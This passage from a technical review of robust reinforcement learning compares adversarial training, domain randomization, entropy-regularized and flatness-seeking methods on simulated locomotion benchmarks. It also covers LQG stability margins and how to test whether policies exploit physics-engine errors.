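The method also depends on a good guess about what will change. The pendulum's uncertainty set originally contained lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres. The researchers replaced the longest with 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 metres and tested on lengths of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. Return was higher when the replacement was closer to the test lengths.

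### When the adversary is too strong

RARL's training can be unstable, and its successors have mostly been attempts to fix that. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the states that a simulated walker passed through during adversarial training. In many of them the robot had already collapsed, with its torso low and hardly any movement, and a policy learns little about running from such states.

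They identified a second problem in methods built on SAC. The adversary's disturbances make SAC's two critics disagree more. SAC uses the lower of the two estimates to avoid overestimating return, but when the critics disagree more, this makes it persistently underestimate return.

Their method, RACER, adds a penalty for disagreement between the critics and changes what the adversary earns:

adversary's reward = −(robot's reward + R)

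R grows as the robot gets closer to falling, so the adversary gains less by attacking an unstable robot and concentrates on one that is still running well.

Wu and colleagues compared the finished policies by freezing each one and training a new adversary against it. RACER had the highest average over five seeds on all four tasks. On a running task for the walker, it averaged 300 points against 258 for RARL, with standard deviations of about 50. On a task in which Hopper has to stand, RACER averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 191. Two of the three earlier successors to RARL tested, CAT and MixedNE-LD, scored below RARL on every task.

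The same table includes plain SAC, which faced no adversary, so its scores are nominal returns. On the walker task, RACER averaged 300 under attack, compared with 261 for SAC without one. Since the attack is unlikely to have helped RACER, its nominal return was probably higher than SAC's too.

### Plain PPO holds its own on cart-pole

Independent tests have been less favourable to the robust methods. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Catherine Glossop and colleagues used the task of balancing a pole on a cart to compare PPO and SAC with RARL and RAP, a version of RARL that trains against a population of adversaries. They applied five disturbances (white noise, a step, an impulse, a sawtooth wave and a triangle wave) to the physics, the motor commands and the sensor readings, and ran 25 episodes for each test.

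PPO was often the best of the four algorithms. It kept an almost ideal return while a steady extra force of up to 5 newtons acted on the cart, and it also led under steps in the sensor readings, impulses to the pole, and sawtooth waves in the motor commands. RAP led when white noise affected the motor commands, and RARL was marginally ahead when a steady force pushed the pole. SAC did slightly better than PPO under small steps but failed sooner as the steps grew, so their ranking reversed even though neither had robust training.

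The researchers also trained PPO and RAP with white noise. Policies trained without noise nearly always performed best, even in noisy tests, and doubling PPO's training to two million steps did not change this. Noise in the sensor readings during training reduced the return almost to zero, so adding a disturbance to training can prevent the policy from learning the task.

Domain randomization did much better in their supplementary experiments. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO with low, medium and high ranges of pole length, pole mass and cart mass, and measured the error in the cart-pole's position, so lower numbers are better:

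| Test | PPO | Low range | Medium range | High range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.179 | 0.148 | 0.160 | 0.276 |
| Parameters × 1.5 | 17.272 | 11.379 | 0.325 | 0.181 |
| Parameters × 8 | 6.876 | 6.133 | 5.058 | 3.638 |
| Sensor and motor noise | 2.531 | 0.501 | 0.629 | 0.347 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.582 | 9.987 | 2.349 | 1.511 |

The high range is last in the nominal test and first in all four others. Kendall's tau between the nominal ranking and each disturbed ranking is −0.33 in three of the tests and 0 in the test with noise. The high range raises the nominal error by only about 0.1, while the error with parameters multiplied by 1.5 falls by 17. The low and medium ranges both beat plain PPO in every row, so the only trade-off is in choosing among the ranges. The nominal differences are small compared with their spreads, which run from 0.043 to 0.092, so the order of the first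 three columns in the nominal row could easily change.

The advantage of PPO with domain randomization shrank on a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle. It stopped improving early in training and clearly led the other methods only when the drone was unusually light. RARL and RAP beat PPO on this task under the kinds of disturbance they had trained against. Neither task involves legs, so the results may differ for a walking robot.

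### Twenty algorithms on the same tests

Most of these studies compared a few methods on tests the researchers chose themselves. Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 robust, in 220 perturbed settings. By their count, an earlier benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium (2025), covered only four robust algorithms. Half of the 220 settings were for offline algorithms and half for online ones, which learn by interacting with the simulator. The team trained every method with five seeds and ran 20 episodes per setting, nearly always with the final checkpoint.

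Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d account for 144 of the 220 settings but only half the weight in the overall score, because each task counts equally and half of the tasks involve something else, such as driving a car or moving through a maze. The mix of tasks affects the overall comparison because algorithms that reuse old experience, like SAC, generally scored higher on locomotion, while those that don't, like PPO, did better at driving and in one of the mazes.

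The robust group leads by 10.3 points at the mildest severity level and by half that at the harshest. In a reversal, the more robust method would instead start behind and gain ground, as policy B does against policy A. The 220 settings don't include the nominal simulator, where the robot is unchanged, so these figures don't show which group leads there. But the robust group was already ahead there unless it gained more than ten points on the other group between the unchanged robot and the mildest changes.

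The lead probably narrows because every method is failing at the harshest level. When gravity or motor strength changes by 40%, many policies fall early regardless of how they were trained, so their scores move closer together. Training ranges may also contribute, since DR-SAC's range ends at the values in the mildest locomotion tests and it did not train on anything beyond them.

### Gains over the right baseline

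Part of the robust group's lead comes from the algorithms underneath. A robust method built on a strong standard algorithm will beat the average standard algorithm even if the robust part does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated each group's gain in two ways, with 95% intervals for the gain over the base algorithm:

| Group of methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over average of all six standard algorithms |
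|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule (such as ATLA) | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changed simulator (DR and RARL) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated experience | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The gain over the base algorithm is smaller than the gain over the average standard algorithm in every row except the third, where only one method had a matching base. In the last row, the two gains differ by 7.3 points. All the methods in that row build on IQL, so this difference is roughly IQL's own lead over the average standard algorithm. About three quarters of the group's apparent advantage would have been there without any robust training.

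The online groups keep a clear advantage over their base algorithms, but differences in training length also complicate the comparison in the first row. Two of the three methods in that row, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about five million steps, while PPO, their base algorithm, trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept this arrangement because the original ATLA experiments used it. The extra steps may have helped or hurt, since perturbed return fell as training continued in the PPO run on Walker2d. Without a PPO run of five million steps, the effect of the adversary can't be separated from the effect of longer training. The second row doesn't have this problem, because DR-SAC trained for as long as SAC and the PPO version of RARL for as long as PPO.

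### What a method's target predicts

In the 22 Hopper tests described earlier, DR-SAC led under changed physics, which it was designed for, and under delays, which it never trained with. ATLA-SA-PPO also led on the disturbance it was designed for, as well as on faulty motors, which it never trained with. RARL was designed for changed physics too, but did not lead on it. A method's stated purpose is therefore some guide to what it can do, but a poor basis for choosing between methods with the same purpose.

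Methods that handle single disturbances well can still do badly when several occur together. Chen and colleagues combined changes in Hopper's mass, friction and motor strength with occasional pushes of 119 newtons, noisy torques and a delay of one or two steps. They tested only ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, the strongest online and offline robust methods, and both fell below half their nominal scores. The delay alone, at most 16 milliseconds, cut the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over.

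They also trained five variants of PPO on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, with three seeds each. The performance score was the average return in five conditions, including a very slippery floor, a body 50% heavier and a delay of 80 milliseconds. The survival score was the share of episodes in which the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest performance scores survived only about a quarter of those episodes.

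Both scores come from disturbed simulators, so this reversal is between two measures of robustness, not between nominal return and robustness. RRLS showed a similar conflict between its worst-case and average-case scores. A policy can do badly under delay and still earn a high average, because delay was only one of the five conditions.

SPiDR-PPO had the best return and survival under delay. It combines domain randomization with a penalty in situations where differently randomized simulators predict different next states. However, the methods were not trained equally. SPiDR-PPO, ATLA-PPO and DR-PPO trained under varied conditions, while plain PPO and RAMU-PPO trained only in the nominal simulator.

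### Wider randomization is not reliably better

Since randomization can be added to any algorithm, it might help some more than others and change their order. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested this with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained each algorithm without randomization and at four levels of it, multiplying the nominal values by factors in these ranges:

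| Level | Mass | Friction | Length of limbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |

Joint damping and motor strength also varied. One set of 15 test simulators used the narrow ranges. A second set used only the parts of the broad ranges outside the narrow ones, so policies trained on the narrow ranges had not seen those values in training.

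Randomisation did not consistently favour any of the three algorithms. It helped SAC a great deal on the walker's walking and standing tasks, but lowered return for several other combinations of algorithm and task. Hamed and colleagues found no evidence that SAC and TD-MPC2 perform badly under randomised physics, as PPO's popularity for training real robots might suggest.

In the second set of tests, policies trained on wider ranges (broad or extensive) did not consistently beat those trained on smaller ones (narrow or moderate), even though the wider ranges included the region being tested. On a task in which a robot finger spins an object, narrow training worked well for all three algorithms in simulators entirely outside the training range.

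The researchers say this happens because a wide range spreads the training thinly and makes the problem harder. By a rough calculation, only about one extensive episode in 600 has all five factors within the narrow ranges, assuming the simulator draws them independently and uniformly. Extensive training therefore gives a policy hardly any practice on robots close to the nominal one, while narrow training uses only such robots.

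For each combination of algorithm, task and level, Hamed and colleagues trained with several seeds but tested transfer only for the best run. The results therefore don't show how often training fails, which randomization probably makes more common. The spread they plot is across test simulators, so a difference between two levels on one task may be due to chance variation between seeds.

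## Whether high return and robustness must trade off

Adversarial training sometimes raised nominal return along with robustness, so improving one does not always reduce the other. The definitions imply a conflict only for policies that are already the best possible at one of the two goals.

### The robust objective

Let U be the uncertainty set, and let it include the nominal setting e₀. Each policy π then has a nominal return N and a worst-case return W:

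N(π) = J(π, e₀)

W(π) = minimum over e in U of J(π, e)

The robust objective is to find the policy with the highest W, whereas ordinary training looks for the highest N. Call the two winners π_nom and π_rob, and suppose that both come from the same class of policies, such as all networks of a certain size. Then

N(π_nom) ≥ N(π_rob)

W(π_rob) ≥ W(π_nom)

The first inequality holds because no policy in the class has a higher N than π_nom, and the second because none has a higher W than π_rob. Both are strict if π_nom and π_rob are different policies and each is the only policy with the highest value on its measure. If one policy has both the highest N and the highest W, there is no trade-off between them.

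The definitions also limit how far π_rob can fall below the best possible nominal return. Since U includes the nominal setting, the nominal return of π_rob is at least W(π_rob). If its return is 4,800 in its worst setting and the best possible nominal return is 5,000, its nominal return is at most 200 points below the best.

None of this restricts policies that fall short of the optimum. If the best possible nominal return is 5,000, a policy with a nominal return of 4,000 and a worst case of 500 can be worse on both measures than one with 4,500 and 2,500. RARL beat TRPO in the nominal simulator, so TRPO had not found the nominal optimum. The negative correlations that Zhao and colleagues found among PPO variants don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because another policy might beat all the variants on both scores.

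The training method can also bring high return and robustness into conflict. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) compares standard training with adversarially robust training and finds a tension between optimality and robustness in practice, even though they are consistent in theory.

A policy can also be fragile simply because its reward has no term for robustness. Gillen and Byl (2020) found in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* that Hopper policies fell after roughly 100 footsteps under random pushes of 5 to 15 newtons. A steadier gait might have been only slightly slower.

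### A fast gait on a slippery floor

A hypothetical runner receives a reward at each of 1,000 steps equal to its speed in metres per second. One policy runs at 5 metres per second and falls early on a slippery floor, while a second runs at 3.5 metres per second and stays upright on both slippery and normal floors. A third policy runs fast but slows down when it senses a slip.

| Policy | Normal floor | Slippery floor |
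|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5,000 | 500 |
| Slow | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Fast, slows on slip | 5,000 | 3,500 |

If only the first two are available, the nominal optimum is the fast gait and the robust optimum is the slow one. Both inequalities are strict, since 5,000 exceeds 3,500 and 3,500 exceeds 500. When the floor is slippery with probability p, the fast gait earns on average

5,000 × (1 − p) + 500 × p = 5,000 − 4,500p

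This equals 3,500 at p = 1/3, so the fast gait has the higher average return when fewer than a third of floors are slippery. The slow gait always scores higher on the robust objective, which does not depend on p. If one floor in 100 is slippery, choosing the slow gait lowers the average return by 1,455 points per episode.

The third policy matches the better of the two gaits on each floor, so the trade-off disappears, having existed only because the first two policies had to run at one speed everywhere. Allowing a larger class of policies can raise the best nominal return and the best worst-case return, and can never lower either, although the larger class may be harder to search.

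A runner that senses the floor still loses some return if it must test the floor before it can safely speed up. If it spends the first 100 steps at 3.5 metres per second, its return on a normal floor is 350 + 4,500 = 4,850, so robustness lowers its return by 150 points instead of 1,500. The runner may also need memory, because a slip and a normal stride might look the same in a single reading of positions and velocities.

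### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

In classical control theory, engineers can sometimes calculate the nominal optimum exactly. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control assumes that the system follows linear equations, that the quantity to minimize is the sum of squared deviations and squared commands, and that the noise is normally distributed. The optimal controller then combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the system's state from noisy readings, with a fixed set of gains that converts the estimate into a command.

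The optimal controller has a guaranteed safety margin when it receives exact readings instead of the filter's estimates. The system stays stable even if the motors have only a little over half their assumed strength. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller relies on the filter.

Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables and one motor command. Let q be the cost of deviations relative to effort, and σ the intensity of the noise that disturbs the system. The optimal gains are proportional to f and the filter's corrections to d, where

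f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

If the motor is really m times as strong as the controller assumes, stability requires at least that

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The lower condition fails once m reaches 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, this upper limit is about 1.06, and a full stability calculation gives a lower limit of about 0.92. With exact readings, the same gains would keep the system stable for any m above 0.47. With q = σ = 1,000, a motor just 0.1% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. Increasing q and σ further brings the upper limit arbitrarily close to 1.

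The problem comes from the filter, which uses the assumed motor strength to predict each command's effect. If the assumption is wrong, so are the estimates, and the controller responds to errors that its own commands helped to create. Doyle pointed out that control engineers had often treated raising q or σ as a way to make a design less sensitive, whereas here it makes the design more sensitive.

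Doyle's counterexample shows that LQG controllers are not guaranteed to have adequate stability margins, though many do. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010), an LQG controller may work very well at the assumed strength but be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1 times that value, so engineers should spend the time saved by automatic design on checking the result. Doyle suggested that a slightly suboptimal filter might make the controller more robust, which would mean giving up some nominal performance.

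In Doyle's system, exact optimisation for one model was enough to make the controller fragile, even without a neural network, foot contacts or a shortage of training data.

### How much nominal return to give up

When slippery floors are rare, the slow gait sacrifices a lot of return for protection that is seldom needed. Xu and Mannor (2006) addressed this problem in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* by looking for every Pareto efficient policy, meaning one where no other policy improves nominal or worst-case performance without lowering the other. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, consisting of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

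With only the fast and slow gaits, a runner can compromise by choosing the fast one with probability x at the start of each episode:

N = 3,500 + 1,500x

W = 3,500 − 3,000x

All these mixtures are Pareto efficient, and each extra point of nominal return lowers worst-case return by two points. A user who gives N a weight of λ and W a weight of 1 − λ should choose the policy that always runs fast if λ is above 2/3 and the one that always runs slowly if λ is below 2/3.

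When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor's method finds all the efficient policies by parametric linear programming, which tracks how the best solution changes as a weight like λ varies. Linear programming suits this case because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, and these frequencies don't depend on the uncertain rewards.

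A heavier torso or a slippery floor changes the transition probabilities instead. For that case, Xu and Mannor showed that the best compromise may depend on the history as well as the current state, and that finding it is intractable in general. The runner that slows down after a slip helps explain why history can matter. A slip three steps ago is evidence about the floor, so the best command for the same posture can depend on whether the runner slipped.

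A less drastic alternative is to account for extreme model settings being less likely than mild ones. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) does this by describing the uncertainty with a series of nested sets, each with its own confidence level.

### What entropy protects against

SAC's bonus for random actions might provide robustness without an adversary or a varied simulator. SAC is a maximum-entropy method, which means that it maximises the average of

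Σ [r(s, a) + α × H(π(·|s))]

Here r is the reward for action a in state s, H is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's actions in that state, and α sets the weight of the entropy bonus. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates the idea with a robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. Standard training found one route, while maximum-entropy training found many. When the researchers added an obstacle, some of those many routes still worked.

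Their main theorem sets α = 1 and concerns changes in the dynamics. Let p(s'|s, a) be the probability of the next state s' in the training simulator, p̃ the same probability in a changed simulator, T the number of steps, and J_ent the maximum-entropy objective. If rewards are positive and p has finite entropy, then

minimum over p̃ of J_ent(π; p̃, r) ≥ T × exp(J_ent(π; p, r̄))

r̄ = (1/T) × log r(s, a) + H(s'|s, a)

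Raising the right-hand side, which depends only on the training simulator, therefore raises a floor under the worst case. The minimum covers every p̃ that satisfies

average of Σ log ∬ p(s'|s, a) / p̃(s'|s, a) da ds' ≤ ε

The sum runs over the steps of an episode in the training simulator. The ratio is large when a transition that is common in training is rare in the changed simulator. ε limits the total change an adversary can make, whether through large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, so this lower bound is higher for a more random policy.

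Under the theorem, making a policy robust for the reward r requires training it on a different reward, r̄, which includes a logarithm that gives low-reward steps more influence. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, so the theorem does not mean that SAC policies trained on forward speed will keep their speed on a heavier robot. Calculating r̄ can also require knowing how random the dynamics are in each state.

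The standard MuJoCo tasks also don't meet the theorem's conditions. After the random start, the current state and command determine the next state exactly. Because the states are continuous, the entropy of p is then negative infinity rather than finite. In the researchers' worked example, which has normally distributed noise, an adversary that shifts the next state must also increase the noise, because the shift alone would exceed any budget. A heavier torso, however, shifts the motion without adding noise.

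Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set of disturbances differs from the usual ones in robust control, which the method may not protect against. A second theorem covers changes to the reward function. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows that other penalties on the policy give similar protection, so robustness to reward changes isn't specific to entropy.

The experiments are more encouraging, and those that report undisturbed performance show little sign that robustness reduced return. Policies trained with every value of α did well when the puck was left alone, but only those trained with the largest value coped with the larger shifts when the researchers moved it partway through an episode. In a peg-insertion task, standard and maximum-entropy training both succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly, but only maximum-entropy training did when it moved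 by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. On tasks with changed masses, training with a large α did at least as well as the two adversarial methods of Tessler and colleagues.

These tests leave out false sensor readings, under which *ARCUS-H* found SAC more prone to collapse than TD3. They also depend on a relatively large α, but SAC usually adjusts α automatically, often to a small value.

### Robustness without the entropy reward

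SAC uses entropy in two places. Its policy update favours random actions in the current state, and its critics count future randomness as a reward. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) introduced SACLite, which removes the entropy reward from the critics but keeps entropy in the policy update.

Yu and colleagues trained SAC and SACLite, a version without the entropy reward, to cross a small map, then tested them with an L-shaped obstacle added. Over 500 episodes, SACLite averaged a return of 9.68 and SAC 9.46. SACLite doesn't maximise the objective in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, so the theorem can't be the full explanation for SAC's robustness on this kind of task. One simple map is limited evidence, and Yu and colleagues call it preliminary. On Hopper, Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the two versions had very similar learning curves, so the entropy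 reward made little difference to nominal return, but Yu and colleagues did not change the physics of those robots.

Elsewhere the entropy reward did lower return. In one small test, the agent lost 0.05 points per step until it reached the end of a chain. With α fixed at 0.2, acting at random earned it an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so it gained a net 0.09 per step by staying and never learned to finish. Similarly, a simulated two-legged walker did the splits for a time and stayed on the ground, which prolonged the episode and collected more entropy bonus. SACLite soon abandoned this behaviour.

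These failures could be temporary, since SAC normally reduces α as training goes on. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that entropy can also lead to the wrong policy after training has converged. In the paper's simplest example, an agent chooses between a good state and a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, the agent earns 1 point for a number from −0.1 to 0.1 and loses 20 for any other. In the bad state, it loses 1 point whichever number it picks.

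The good state is clearly better for an agent that can act precisely. But precision confines its choice to an interval of length 0.2, which has an entropy of log 0.2 = −1.61. In the bad state it can choose anywhere in an interval of length 2, with an entropy of log 2 = 0.69. With α = 1, and ignoring a small discount for later rewards, the two states are worth

good: 1 − 1.61 = −0.61

bad: −1 + 0.69 = −0.31

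A maximum-entropy agent therefore prefers the bad state. SAC made this choice in their experiment, while PPO learned the right one. The preference reverses if α is below about 0.87, so the result depends on the size of the bonus relative to the rewards. The researchers also proved that one can add states to any task so that the maximum-entropy optimum becomes as bad as the worst policy, while the true optimum stays the same. The proof does not establish how common such tasks are.

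Realistic control problems can have the same structure if success at some moment requires a precise command and a careless one leads to a state from which the controller cannot recover. In tests with five seeds, PPO beat SAC at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At one point, when the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC steered it further away, while PPO braked and turned back. When Zhang and colleagues let SAC ignore entropy in states where entropy strongly affected the estimated values, SAC mostly corrected its mistakes with the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is good evidence that entropy had caused them.

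SAC did better than PPO on Hopper, where the entropy bonus encouraged a risky forward lean that later led to higher returns. The bonus's effect on return therefore depends on the task. All these comparisons measured return under training conditions, so they don't show that SAC gained robustness in exchange for the return it lost. A quadrotor that cannot follow its path in the nominal simulator has little performance to lose when the simulator changes.

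### Policies that tolerate changes to their own weights

Another proposed source of robustness is flatness, meaning that small changes to a network's weights have little effect on return. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies flatness alongside entropy, which earlier work found to smooth the relation between weights and return.

Evolution strategies favour flatness directly. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that the version they studied maximises

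average of J(θ + σz)

where θ is the list of weights, z is random noise and σ is a fixed scale. In an invented case with one weight, suppose that a narrow peak earns 6,000 within 0.01 of its centre and nothing outside, while a broad plateau earns 5,000 everywhere. With σ = 0.02, only 38% of samples centred on the peak land on it, for an average of about 2,300, so the strategy prefers the plateau. With σ = 0.002, nearly all of them land on the peak and it wins.

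To test this on Humanoid, the researchers trained policies with an evolution strategy, TRPO and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies its best policies with small random changes. They took ten policies from each, all with a return of about 6,000. They then created 1,000 versions of each policy by randomly changing its roughly 167,000 weights, and divided the median return of these versions by the original return. This ratio is a fair measure because the original returns were nearly equal. The evolution strategy's policies kept significantly more of their return than the others (p < 0.01).

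Because the Humanoid test compared policies with equal returns, it also can't show whether the evolution strategy gave up nominal return. In experiments on artificial landscapes, an evolution strategy with a large σ could end with a lower or higher return than ordinary gradient ascent. It stopped early where the path to the highest return became steadily narrower, while gradient ascent followed the path to the end. Where small peaks lay along the route, gradient ascent got stuck, but the large σ carried the search past them. In the comparison by Flageat and colleagues, evolution strategies got lower returns than SAC on Ant.

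A change in weights is also different from a change in the robot. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether their policies would tolerate other kinds of noise. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, try to make that connection. If return stays constant for every change in the weights up to size E, they argue, it also stays constant for changes in the commands up to a size Δ, where

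Δ ≤ ‖J‖ × E + O(E²)

In this formula, J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each command changes with each weight. A small change in weights produces a small change in commands, so a policy that tolerates small changes in its weights should also tolerate small changes in its commands.

The proposition is weaker than the claim in the paper's title. The formula puts an upper limit on Δ, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum tolerance. The argument also assumes that some change in weights can reproduce each disturbance to the commands. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the proposition with an explicit condition on the Jacobian that ensures this assumption holds. Even then, one change in weights affects the commands in many states, whereas a real disturbance can differ from step to step. Lee and Yoon describe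 their extension to changed physics as informal.

Their experiments support the idea better than the proof does. They combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which shifts the weights a short way in the direction that hurts return most, calculates the update there and applies it to the original weights. They compared the result with PPO, RARL and RNAC (robust natural actor-critic), using five seeds each. SAM+PPO and PPO trained only in the nominal simulator. These are the returns before and after the torso became 20% heavier:

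| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,837 → 3,865 | 3,215 → 1,556 | 4,957 → 782 |
| RNAC | 5,485 → 4,844 | 3,303 → 1,759 | 4,373 → 741 |
| RARL | 6,561 → 6,016 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 4,393 → 4,343 |
| SAM+PPO | 6,562 → 6,210 | 3,499 → 3,508 | 5,205 → 5,284 |

SAM+PPO has the highest return in every column, both before and after the change, so it gave up no nominal return. On Walker2d, PPO leads RARL by 564 points on the normal robot and trails it by 3,561 on the heavier one. This reversal doesn't prove that high return and robustness must trade off, because SAM+PPO beats both methods on both robots.

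The comparison with RARL needs some caution because Lee and Yoon report two different nominal returns for it on HalfCheetah, 4,996 in the test with noisy commands and 6,561 in the table, although the nominal simulator is the same. The nominal returns of PPO and SAM+PPO are consistent across the tests.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from flatness. The researchers measured how sharply return curves in its steepest direction (lower is flatter). SAM reduced this curvature from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah but only from 131 to 81 on Hopper, yet Hopper had a much larger proportional gain with the heavier torso. SAM may instead have helped PPO find better gaits.

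## Telling simulator exploitation from close tuning to one model

In Lee and Yoon's tests on Walker2d, PPO outperformed RARL until the torso became 20% heavier. This reversal has at least two possible causes. The PPO policy may have exploited the simulator to earn a return that no physical robot could match. Or it may have a sound gait whose timing and force suit only one body weight. Testing with a heavier torso cannot distinguish these causes, because either kind of policy can fail. Doyle's optimal controllers had no foot contacts to exploit, but a small error in motor strength still made them unstable.

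An exploit can also survive changes to mass and friction. If a gait gains energy from the way the engine pushes a foot out of the floor, a heavier torso may only change how much it gains. These changes measure how closely a policy is tuned to the modelled robot, but exploitation often depends on how the engine solves the model. The first diagnostic step is therefore to change the solver while keeping the robot model fixed.

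### Exploits on record

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures, describes several clear cases of simulator exploitation. Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers in an engine that used the Euler method, which treats velocities and forces as constant during each time step. Some creatures twitched small body parts very fast, which gave them energy from the integration error and let them swim at unrealistic speeds. In a jumping task, creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, and a bug in the collision code threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these errors, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

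A freely swinging limb shows why fast twitching pays. If the limb swings at ω radians per second and the time step is h, the simplest Euler method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + ω²h²

The correct factor is 1. With ω = 20 (about three swings per second) and h = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 4% per step and about fiftyfold in one second. With ω = 2, the energy grows by only 4% in a second, so ordinary movements look fine. Cutting h to 0.001 reduces the fast limb's gain to 49% per second. A physical robot has no time step, so a return that depends on h is suspect.

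Cheney and colleagues, in the same collection, evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The force that pushed the cells out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers added damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose the time step. The anecdotes include no scores from before and after the fixes, so they show that search can find such errors but not how much the errors add to return.

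Some tricks are physically possible and exploit a fault in the reward rather than the simulator. Sims's first walkers reached a high average speed by growing tall and falling over. A real body that tall would fall too, so a more accurate solver would not have exposed the trick. The same is true of a HalfCheetah policy that tips over and keeps sliding forward, if a real body could slide that way.

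Evidence of simulator exploitation is weaker for the standard MuJoCo tasks. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that random search for linear controllers matched the best scores on all the benchmark tasks and found some peculiar gaits for the humanoid. A strange gait with a high score is worth investigating, but it does not show that the physics engine supplied free energy.

Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, showed that the contact model can shape a gait. Their simplest floor acts as a spring and damper:

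upward force = k × d − c × min(v, 0)

Researchers trained a simulated quadruped with an algorithm that uses the derivatives of the simulated physics. It learned to hop on a floor modeled as a damped spring, where the contact force depends on how far the foot has sunk in and on its vertical velocity. With rigid contact it placed its feet in unreasonable patterns and sometimes fell, and with a smoothed version of rigid contact it walked steadily. The quality of the derivatives changed along with the floor, so the hopping does not prove that the quadruped exploited the simulator.

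### Changing only the numerics

The cheapest test runs the finished policy again in the same engine with more accurate numerical settings. It needs no new training. Three settings matter most:

- **Integration step.** Halve it and double the number of physics steps per command. In HalfCheetah, the engine takes five steps of 0.01 seconds for each command, so the test would use ten steps of 0.005. Without the second change, the policy would issue commands twice as often, which is a different task.
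- **Solver iterations.** More iterations bring the forces at contacts and joint limits closer to the exact solution.
- **Contact softness.** Stiffer contact lets the feet sink less far into the floor.

The tester changes one setting at a time and keeps refining it until the return stops changing. The return of a sound gait should settle near its original value, while return that comes from a numerical error should shrink with the error. Single episodes will differ in any case, because contact magnifies tiny differences in position, so the tester needs to compare averages over many episodes. The tester also needs to run the other leaderboard policies with the same change, to see how much return an ordinary gait loses.

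*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to robot arms. Its tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step, replays the episode exactly, and repeats it with one solver setting changed just before a suspicious contact. In one episode, a can inside a basket jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while the robot wasn't touching it. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly detected an overlap of about two centimetres with the basket's thin wall and removed it in a single step. On five tasks with containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included an error of this kind. After the researchers repaired the collision check, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89. The error had lowered the policy's score, so a faulty simulator can distort a ranking even if no policy exploits it.

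Exact replay is less useful for a running robot because the replayed commands don't respond to the robot's position, so a small difference can soon become a fall. Replay can still show whether one suspicious push disappears, but measuring the effect on return requires letting the policy react.

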